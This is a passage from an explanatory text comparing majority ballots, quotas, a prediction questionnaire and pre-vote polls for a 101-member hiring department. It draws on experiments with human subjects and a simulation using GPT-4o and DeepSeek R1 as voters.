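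Another is the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. Some difference between the two groups' predictions is rational, since a favourable impression is evidence that others had one too. People in a minority also sometimes know that they are in one, as the Philadelphia question showed.

Suppose, however, that the members of a very large department are all contingent and all overestimate, by the same number of points, how many others share their impression. Those with a favourable impression predict too many favourable reports, and those with an unfavourable one predict too few. These errors partly offset each other in an average, so a department that uses the average still reaches the right answer as long as the overestimate is below about 12.7 points. The median is always the prediction of someone with a favourable impression, because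 most members have one whether or not the candidate is good. A department that uses the median therefore starts rejecting good candidates once the overestimate passes 6.7 points.

The margin is even smaller in the actual department of 101. If members with a favourable impression predicted 63 per cent instead of 58, A would need 64 reports. Good candidates would then get the job only 27 per cent of the time, and accuracy would fall from 0.92 to 0.56. A trial of the questionnaire therefore needs to record the gap between the two groups' predictions as well as the average prediction.

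Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to state their best guess, but that guess can still be wrong. Morton and colleagues asked 25 students who had just answered 30 quiz questions to estimate how many they had got right. An exact estimate earned 50 Danish kroner, and the payment fell by 5 kroner for each question the estimate was off. On average, the students estimated that they had answered 67 per cent correctly, but the actual figure was 60 per cent. They were estimating their own performance, so the size of the error may not carry over to predictions about colleagues.

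### Talking or seeing a poll first

In Goeree and Yariv's (2011) experiment, committee members knew their own preferences but not one another's. When they could talk freely before voting, different voting rules produced similar results, as Gerardi and Yariv's theorem would suggest. Han and colleagues say these results resemble those of informative voting on a single ballot. The experiment therefore shows that people will share information, but it does not show that they will correct for a bias in it, as the department's members would have to.

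The theory of two-round voting also predicts that friendly and unfriendly members will misreport their impressions in the poll, and that their colleagues will allow for this. Real people may be less consistent. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2020) studied whether concern for others or limits on reasoning explain what members with different preferences tell each other. The results fit a model in which people differ in how far they reason.

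A few naively honest members would do little harm in the department. If a fifth of each camp voted on their impressions in the poll while everyone else assumed those members were voting for their favourites, accuracy would fall from 0.94 to about 0.92. The extra honest votes help good candidates pass the cut-off of 58, but they also help some poor ones.

The larger danger is that members assume the option leading the poll is the better choice. Morton and colleagues tested how people react to others' votes when the majority may be wrong. They recruited 291 students at the University of Copenhagen and asked most of them to decide 30 quiz questions by majority vote in groups of five. Each question had two answers, and the groups changed from question to question. Everyone earned 10 kroner for each correct group decision, regardless of their own vote.

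Participants first chose an answer and could then change it. In between, some saw how earlier participants had voted. Others learned what share of the earlier participants had been right, but not which answer was right. A baseline group received no information.

Morton and colleagues sorted the questions using a separate session in which students answered alone. They classed 15 questions as easy, because at least 60 per cent of those students got them right, and eight as misleading, because 40 per cent or fewer did. They classed the other seven as hard.

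| Correct group decisions | Easy | Hard | Misleading | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 87% | 53% | 28% | 63% |
| Earlier participants' votes | 97% | 41% | 8% | 60% |
| Share of earlier participants who were right | 90% | 50% | 29% | 65% |

The baseline results are close to what Condorcet's theorem predicts. On easy questions, 76 per cent of individuals were right. A majority vote among five such people, voting independently, would be right about 91 per cent of the time, and the actual groups were right 87 per cent of the time. On misleading questions, only 36 per cent of individuals were right. The predicted accuracy for groups was therefore 25 per cent, and their actual accuracy was 28 per cent.

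Seeing earlier votes strengthened both effects. It helped on easy questions but reduced correct decisions on misleading ones from 28 to 8 per cent. Morton and colleagues had predicted this, since voters who don't know that a question is misleading have good reason to trust a clear majority.

Participants who learned the earlier success rate made poor use of it. If most earlier participants were wrong, voters who would normally have given the popular answer should switch. If everyone had done so, groups would have been right on roughly 75 per cent of the misleading questions. They were right on only 29 per cent, about the same as with no information. Having the information in front of them was not enough for these participants to use it well, which tempers the encouraging result with visible votes in Esponda and Vespa's experiment.

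The second choice in this experiment resembles the binding round after a poll, but participants saw votes from earlier sessions rather than from their own group, and nobody told them which questions were misleading. Members of the department, by contrast, know that even a poor candidate impresses 60 per cent of people, so they have reason to expect a favourable majority in the poll whether the candidate is good or poor.

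We don't know whether they would use this knowledge or simply back the poll leader. An experiment could test this by giving some groups only the poll result, and others both the result and the totals to expect for a good and a poor candidate.

### AI models as voters

Han and colleagues simulated two-round voting with AI models of early 2025. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek R1, which is made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and writes out its reasoning before answering. AI models have advanced greatly since then, so the results don't show how current ones would behave.

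In each simulated vote, 40 copies of the same model played recruiters deciding whether to hire a candidate. The instructions made five friendly, three unfriendly and 32 contingent. Good and poor candidates were equally likely. With unbiased signals, good candidates made a favourable impression 80 per cent of the time and poor ones 20 per cent. With biased signals, the figures were 80 and 60 per cent, as in the department.

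Some voters received these probabilities as numbers, and others received vague descriptions, such as that the probability of a good impression of a qualified candidate was "well above half". Han and colleagues ran 50 votes for each combination of settings. They gave the same impressions to two sets of voters, one that cast a single ballot and one that took part in a poll first.

When signals were unbiased, both models reached the informed majority decision every time, with or without a poll, but their results differed when signals were biased. For comparison, the last row below gives calculated accuracies for contingent voters who either follow their impressions on the single ballot or follow them in the poll and then apply Bayes' rule to the poll total.

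| Biased signals | Single ballot, exact numbers | Poll first, exact numbers | Single ballot, vague description | Poll first, vague description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Calculated | 0.55 | 0.90 | – | – |

On the single ballot, both models did about as well as voters who follow their impressions. With a poll and exact numbers, R1 came close to the best result that its voters' information allowed. A poor candidate can expect about 24 votes in this poll and a good one about 31, so contingent voters should back a candidate who gets at least 28. R1's voters evidently used a cut-off near 28, even though 21 votes would have been a majority.

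With only 50 votes per setting, the accuracies are imprecise. R1's 0.88 is 44 correct decisions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.94. The improvement from 28 to 44 correct decisions is too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the difference between 44 with exact numbers and 39 with vague descriptions.

GPT-4o gained nothing from the poll. The reason can't be determined from its accuracy, which would be near 0.5 whether voters stuck to their first vote or backed the poll's leader. To benefit from the poll, voters who stuck to their first vote would have to learn that it contains useful information, while those who backed the leader would have to learn that a majority in the poll is not necessarily evidence for the leading option.

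The answers that Han and colleagues print give some idea of how R1 reached its votes. In one single-ballot example, a contingent voter with a bad impression correctly calculates a one-third probability that the candidate is qualified and an expected total of about 26 votes in favour, then votes against. The answer doesn't mention what a tie would reveal. Han and colleagues report that almost all the AI voters revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that many of those given a vague description guessed numbers to use in it.

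In another example, a voter with a good impression of the candidate switches from yes to no after the candidate gets only 14 of 40 votes in the poll. Han and colleagues label this a case of biased signals, but the instructions say that a good impression of an unqualified candidate would be "a rare occurrence". The poll result doesn't fit the biased setting either, because a poor candidate there would get 14 votes or fewer only about three times in 10,000 if everyone followed the recommended strategies. The change of vote is sensible, but a single ballot would have worked as well in this situation.

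An organiser can use a simulation of this kind to test instructions at little expense. If a capable model misreads the description of a poll, people may well misread it too. The simulation also lets a researcher assign preferences directly, which is difficult with people because they already have their own. Han and colleagues suggest using it to prepare experiments with human voters, and also have in mind future votes in which AI models advise people or vote on their behalf.

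The success of R1's voters is much weaker evidence of how people would behave. The models had nothing to gain or lose from the hiring decision, so the simulation can't show how hard real partisans would try to mislead their colleagues. Partisans also made up only a fifth of the simulated voters, compared with more than half of the department. And people may vote carelessly, not vote at all, or distrust the procedure.

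Using 40 copies of one model also makes mistakes more alike than they would be in most human groups. If the model tends to misread a poll in a particular way, most of its copies may do so, and the majority then can't correct the error. People's mistakes would probably vary more and so do less damage to a majority decision.

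## What each procedure demands of people, and whether they trust it

An ordinary majority ballot is easy to explain and count, but the department's contingent members can make it work only by randomising or by picking nine people to disregard their interviews. Schoenebeck and Tao's questionnaire is easier to use, because members can simply answer honestly, but it is harder to explain. Few members could say offhand why 55 favourable reports out of 101 mean a rejection. Either kind of procedure can produce a result that outsiders find hard to check.

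### Who does the arithmetic

Under every procedure, somebody has to decide how many favourable impressions are enough.

| | Ballot with a quota | Questionnaire | Poll before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the cut-off | The designer | The member with the middle prediction | Each contingent member, after seeing the total |
| Who must know the camps and the signal probabilities | The designer | Contingent members | Contingent members |
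| What a contingent member reports | A or R | An impression and a percentage | A or R, twice |
| Rounds of voting | One | One | Two |
| What a layperson needs for a recount | The votes and the quota | The reports and all the predictions | The binding votes |

The poll has simpler rules than the questionnaire because it leaves more work to the voters. On the questionnaire, the organiser compares the number of favourable reports with a cut-off, whereas after a poll each contingent member makes that comparison alone. Working out what to compare the total with takes about as much effort as predicting it, because the expected poll total and an honest prediction on the questionnaire are both weighted averages of what a good and a poor candidate would get.

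A department that keeps records could skip most of this. If the camps stay the same from one candidate to the next, the poll total will average about 58 over many candidates, and members can use that average as their cut-off. If the camps change, relying on the old average is as risky as relying on an outdated quota.

The organiser could also do the arithmetic and announce that a good candidate should get about 62 poll votes and a poor one about 53. This gives the organiser some of the power of a designer who sets a quota, and an organiser who favours the candidate might quote lower figures. But nobody has to follow the organiser's advice. The 30 unfriendly members need only 21 of the 46 contingent members to reject a candidate, so that many sceptics could stop an organiser who understated the figures. If the organiser announces the figures before the poll, nobody can suspect that they were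 chosen to fit the total.

### Natural strategies

Han and colleagues treat a procedure's simplicity as a rough guide to its usability, because guarantees for complex procedures may not hold in practice. They also look for natural equilibria, whose strategies are pure, symmetric and easy to compute.

On an ordinary majority ballot with the department's signals, every accurate equilibrium breaks at least one of these conditions. With a quota of 58, members can meet all the conditions by voting on their impressions, although the conditions don't count the work of choosing the quota. If there is a poll first, members can vote on their impressions in the poll and sincerely afterwards, which is also a pure and symmetric strategy. Calculating the exact cut-off requires logarithms, but members can do nearly as well by comparing the poll total with what they expected.

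Answering the questionnaire honestly is also a pure, symmetric strategy, and making a prediction takes one use of Bayes' rule and one weighted average. By these criteria, the questionnaire is about as natural to use as the poll. Han and colleagues more or less accept this, since they describe the questionnaire as reaching the right decision through a simple equilibrium, and they object mainly to the rules.

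### Seeing that a choice is right

A strategy can be easy to carry out even when people have trouble seeing why it is best. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) studies this problem by comparing two kinds of auction. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and nobody can do better than to bid what the object is worth to them. In an ascending auction, bidders do best by staying in until the price reaches that value. The two formats are strategically equivalent, but people in laboratory experiments are much more likely to find the best strategy in the ascending one.

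Suppose the object is worth $10 to a bidder. If the price in the ascending auction has reached $8, quitting yields nothing, and staying until $10 can't turn out worse. The bidder only has to compare the best result of quitting with the worst result of staying. This comparison doesn't work in the sealed-bid auction, because a bid of $11 might win the object for $7 and a bid of $10 might win nothing. To see that $10 is the right bid, the bidder has to go through the possible rival bids case by case.

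Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, judged from the first point where the two differ. A procedure is *obviously strategy-proof* if everyone has such a strategy. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that people can recognise as always best if they know which outcomes each choice can lead to but can't reason case by case. In an obviously strategy-proof procedure, no group can change its choices so that all its members end up better off.

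No majority vote among 101 people meets this standard, even if each of them is either friendly or unfriendly. A friendly member may see R win after voting A, or A win after voting R. Voting in turn doesn't help, since either alternative can still win after the first vote. To see that A is the right vote, a friendly member has to reason that voting A can't hurt, however the other 100 vote. Most people can presumably manage that with two alternatives, so the standard is too strict to use for comparing voting procedures.

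The poll and the questionnaire with personal cut-offs differ in a similar way to the auctions. Both lead to the same decision if people's cut-offs are the same. But naming a cut-off in advance, as the questionnaire requires, is like making a sealed bid, while judging the one total published in the poll is more like reacting to the current price. Li warns that turning a procedure with several steps into a single report can make the right choice less obvious, even when the outcomes stay the same.

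In Li's own experiment, participants used three pairs of procedures. Both procedures in each pair should have led to the same outcomes, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. Participants chose the best strategy significantly more often in that version, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback. This is indirect evidence in favour of the poll. Everyone in the experiment had a strategy that was best whatever the others did, but the department's contingent members do not.

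### When the best choice depends on other people

Ordinary dominance is a weaker standard that allows case-by-case reasoning. The table shows who has a dominant choice, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever everyone else does.

| | Friendly and unfriendly members | Contingent members |
|---|---|---|
| Single ballot with any quota | Yes | No |
| Questionnaire, original version | Yes | No |
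| Questionnaire on which everyone predicts | Yes, but it means exaggerating | No |
| Poll | No | No |
| Binding vote after the poll | Yes | Yes, if the poll total reveals all their impressions |

The poll has the simplest rules apart from a plain ballot, but it is the only stage at which friendly members have to think about how others will behave. Their poll votes for A help the candidate only if contingent colleagues read a high total for A as a good sign. If those colleagues read it as a bad sign, friendly members should vote R in the poll.

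Contingent members also depend on one another under a quota. With a quota of 58, each does best by following their own impression if the others do. But if nine of the 46 always vote R, perhaps because they read about strategic voting, another contingent member's vote matters only when 32 of the remaining 36 had a favourable impression. In that case, the odds that the candidate is good are about 470 to 1 even for a member with an unfavourable impression, so that member should vote A.

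An honest poll removes this problem for the contingent members, because the poll total already includes all their impressions and the others' binding votes can add nothing to it.

*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018; Jiangtao Li, not the author of the auction paper) proposes a standard for procedures without dominant strategies. A procedure is *strategically simple* if people can find their best choice using only their beliefs about others' preferences and the certainty that others are rational, without needing beliefs about what others believe.

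In a sale with a price cap, the seller names a price no higher than the cap, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer only has to compare the price with what the object is worth to them, and the seller only has to guess how much the buyer would pay. In a double auction, the buyer and seller each name a price without seeing the other's. The seller has to guess the buyer's offer, which depends on what the buyer guesses about the seller, and so on.

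A majority vote between two alternatives is strategically simple when everyone is friendly or unfriendly, because everyone then has a dominant strategy. With three alternatives, only dictatorships give everyone a dominant strategy, but Börgers and Li find other procedures that are strategically simple. For example, a chair can pick two of the three alternatives as finalists and let the other members choose between them by majority. The members have an easy choice, and the chair only needs a belief about what they want.

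This simplicity gives the chair a lot of power. In the earlier example, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, a chair who knows the members' rankings can get any of the three finalists appointed by picking the right pair.

In Börgers and Li's model, people's preferences don't depend on a hidden fact, so it has no contingent voters. If we informally extend their standard to the department, two-round voting does not meet it. To interpret the total, contingent members must believe that all 25 friendly colleagues voted A in the poll. Friendly colleagues have a reason to do that only if they believe that contingent members will read a high total as good news. The questionnaire doesn't meet the standard either. A contingent member can make an honest prediction without considering what the others will predict, but must consider it to tell whether honesty is in their interest.

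Failing this test may not matter much if an organiser can explain the reasoning. Börgers and Li argue that a good strategy doesn't have to be obvious if someone can explain it simply and persuasively, and they note that designers often spend much time on such explanations. An organiser can truthfully tell friendly members that no answer on the questionnaire helps the candidate more than (a), whatever anyone else does. Contingent members need a more careful statement, because they can sometimes gain a little by misreporting. An organiser could tell them that honest answers work well if most colleagues are honest too, and that the possible gain from misreporting is small.

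Promising more than a procedure guarantees would be a mistake. Li points out that participants who don't understand a procedure well may be right to doubt assurances about it. For example, Google's advertising material once appeared to imply that its ad auction was strategy-proof, when it was not.

### What the losing side sees

Suppose 30 of the 46 contingent members have a favourable impression of a candidate. Together with the prior, this makes the probability that the candidate is good only 0.11, so the department should reject. An ordinary majority ballot would accept the candidate by 55 votes to 46. The other procedures all lead to a rejection, but the announcements would look quite different:

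- With a quota of 58, the candidate loses despite a majority of 55 to 46.
- On the questionnaire, 54.5 per cent of the reports are favourable, but the median prediction is 58 per cent.
- In two-round voting, the candidate wins the poll by 55 to 46 and loses the binding vote by 76 to 25.

In about three hiring decisions out of ten, as in this one, A would get more than half of the poll votes but fewer than 58. Under the quota, the friendly members could complain that a majority had voted for their candidate. They couldn't under two-round voting, because three quarters of the department would have voted against the candidate in the round that counted. That seems a real advantage for the poll if the losing side has to accept the result.

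However, the poll also makes the change of mind public. Thirty people voted for the candidate and then, perhaps ten minutes later, voted against. Someone who doesn't know that poor candidates usually win the poll might suspect something improper happened in between. The organiser should therefore explain before the poll that a narrow lead is a bad sign.

Checking the questionnaire's result only requires counting the predictions below the share of favourable reports, not sorting all 101 to find the median. A needs 51 predictions below that share. Here only the 25 zeros entered for friendly members are below it and the other 76 entries are above it, so the candidate loses by 76 to 25, as in the binding vote after a poll.

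If contingent members stated personal cut-offs instead of predictions, the organiser could truthfully announce that the candidate had met the standards of 25 members and fallen short of those of 76. With predictions, this wording would be misleading, since people can predict 58 per cent without thinking it ought to be the standard. Personal cut-offs are therefore easier to defend to someone who lost.

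A recount confirms only that the organiser applied the rule correctly. A layperson can verify that 55 is below the quota of 58, but not that 58 was the right quota. After a poll, nobody outside the group can check whether contingent members used sensible cut-offs, although there is no official cut-off to dispute.

### The question of trust

Han and colleagues write that the questionnaire has a rather sophisticated structure and "may not be trusted by the people", but they give no data to support this. Two of the four authors, Schoenebeck and Tao, had called the same procedure "easy-to-deploy" in 2021.

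The two descriptions are compatible, because a two-question form can be easy to hand out even if people distrust what happens to their answers. The standard of comparison also changed. In 2021, the main alternative was the equilibrium of an ordinary election, which few voters could work out. In 2025, it was a poll, which the same authors were now proposing.

Schoenebeck and Tao expected some suspicion because the organiser enters a prediction of 0 for friendly members and 100 for unfriendly ones. People unfamiliar with the surprisingly popular rule might not realise that this helps them. A friendly member who would have predicted 58 per cent and learns that the organiser entered 0 could easily take it for sabotage. The variant in which everyone predicts avoids this problem but gives both camps a reason to exaggerate.

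Different wording could remove some of the suspicion without changing the procedure. On the original ballot, friendly members don't answer the second question, so they make no prediction that anyone could alter. The form could say next to (a) that this answer gives the candidate the strongest possible support.

Han and colleagues argue that people already know polls before a vote from political elections. But those polls usually question only a sample of voters, who can ignore the result. In the department, all the contingent members take part in the poll, and many of them have to reverse their votes because of the result. People may accept the first round because it is familiar and still be unprepared for the second.

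Schoenebeck and Tao suggest testing their procedure on groups that choose a film to watch. Some members would know more about the films than others, and everyone would rate the film afterwards. The researchers could then compare satisfaction under the questionnaire and under a majority vote. This would show whether the questionnaire leads to better choices, but it may not show whether people trust it, because people who enjoy a film may not care how the group chose it. A hiring department, by contrast, learns much later whether it chose well, so its members have to decide whether to trust the procedure before they see the results.

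A more direct test would build on Börgers and Li's proposal to measure how well people understand and accept an experimenter's explanation of the best strategy. Researchers could explain the quota, the questionnaire and the poll to different groups, show each group a close defeat such as the one above, and ask whether the result was fair. They would need to report friendly members' answers separately, because the losers' acceptance matters most. The experiments that Han and colleagues propose for two-round voting would instead measure whether a poll helps people combine their information and how often it changes the outcome.

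Members may also distrust a procedure for reasons that no explanation can remove. Schoenebeck and Tao point out that their questionnaire, like majority voting, lets a majority impose its will on a minority, and they don't know whether either procedure is fairer. A group of 30 that loses every vote may object to the procedure even if its members understand it perfectly.

### Secret ballots and what to publish

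In a secret ballot, members see only their own vote and the announced result. If a dishonest organiser threw away 20 ballots, no single member could prove it. Li shows that an organiser can run a procedure using only promises that each participant can check alone if and only if the procedure has an obviously strategy-proof version. Majority rule for 101 people has no such version, so members have to rely on something beyond their own observation, such as a public count.

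The simplest safeguard is to have one friendly and one unfriendly member count the ballots together, since each has a reason to catch mistakes that favour the other side. With a quota or a poll, they only need to count the votes for A. With the questionnaire, they also need to count the predictions that fall below the share of favourable reports.

The questionnaire also raises a privacy problem. Answer (a) amounts to admitting that nothing learned in the interview could change one's mind, and some friendly members may not want to put that on paper. They can instead tick (c) and predict 0 per cent, which has exactly the same effect. In the department, all 25 could also tick (c) and predict 58 per cent like everyone else without changing the result. The median would then always be 58, and in the cases where it would otherwise have been 56, the candidate loses either way.

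Written numbers can also identify people. A senior member could tell a junior one to tick (c) and write 63, then look for that number if the organiser published all the predictions. It is safer to publish only the number of favourable reports and the number of predictions below the actual share of favourable reports. Having people tick one of a few boxes instead of writing a number would hide them better, but steps of five percentage points would reduce accuracy too much for the department.

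In two-round voting, both rounds should be secret for a different reason. In the example above, 30 people need to abandon a candidate they have just supported. With a show of hands, they would have to switch in front of their colleagues, and some might stick to their first vote to avoid looking inconsistent. If ten stuck to it, the candidate would still lose by 66 to 35, but if all 30 did, the candidate would get the job.

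The binding totals reveal information about the group, but not about individuals. If all contingent members vote together, the votes for a rejected candidate come only from the friendly camp, and the votes against an accepted candidate come only from the unfriendly camp. If a department thought it had 25 friendly members and a candidate loses 70 to 31, it learns that its estimate was too low. This comes too late for that decision, but it could improve the next one if the same people are likely to take the same sides. The old numbers could mislead members when a candidate comes from another subfield.
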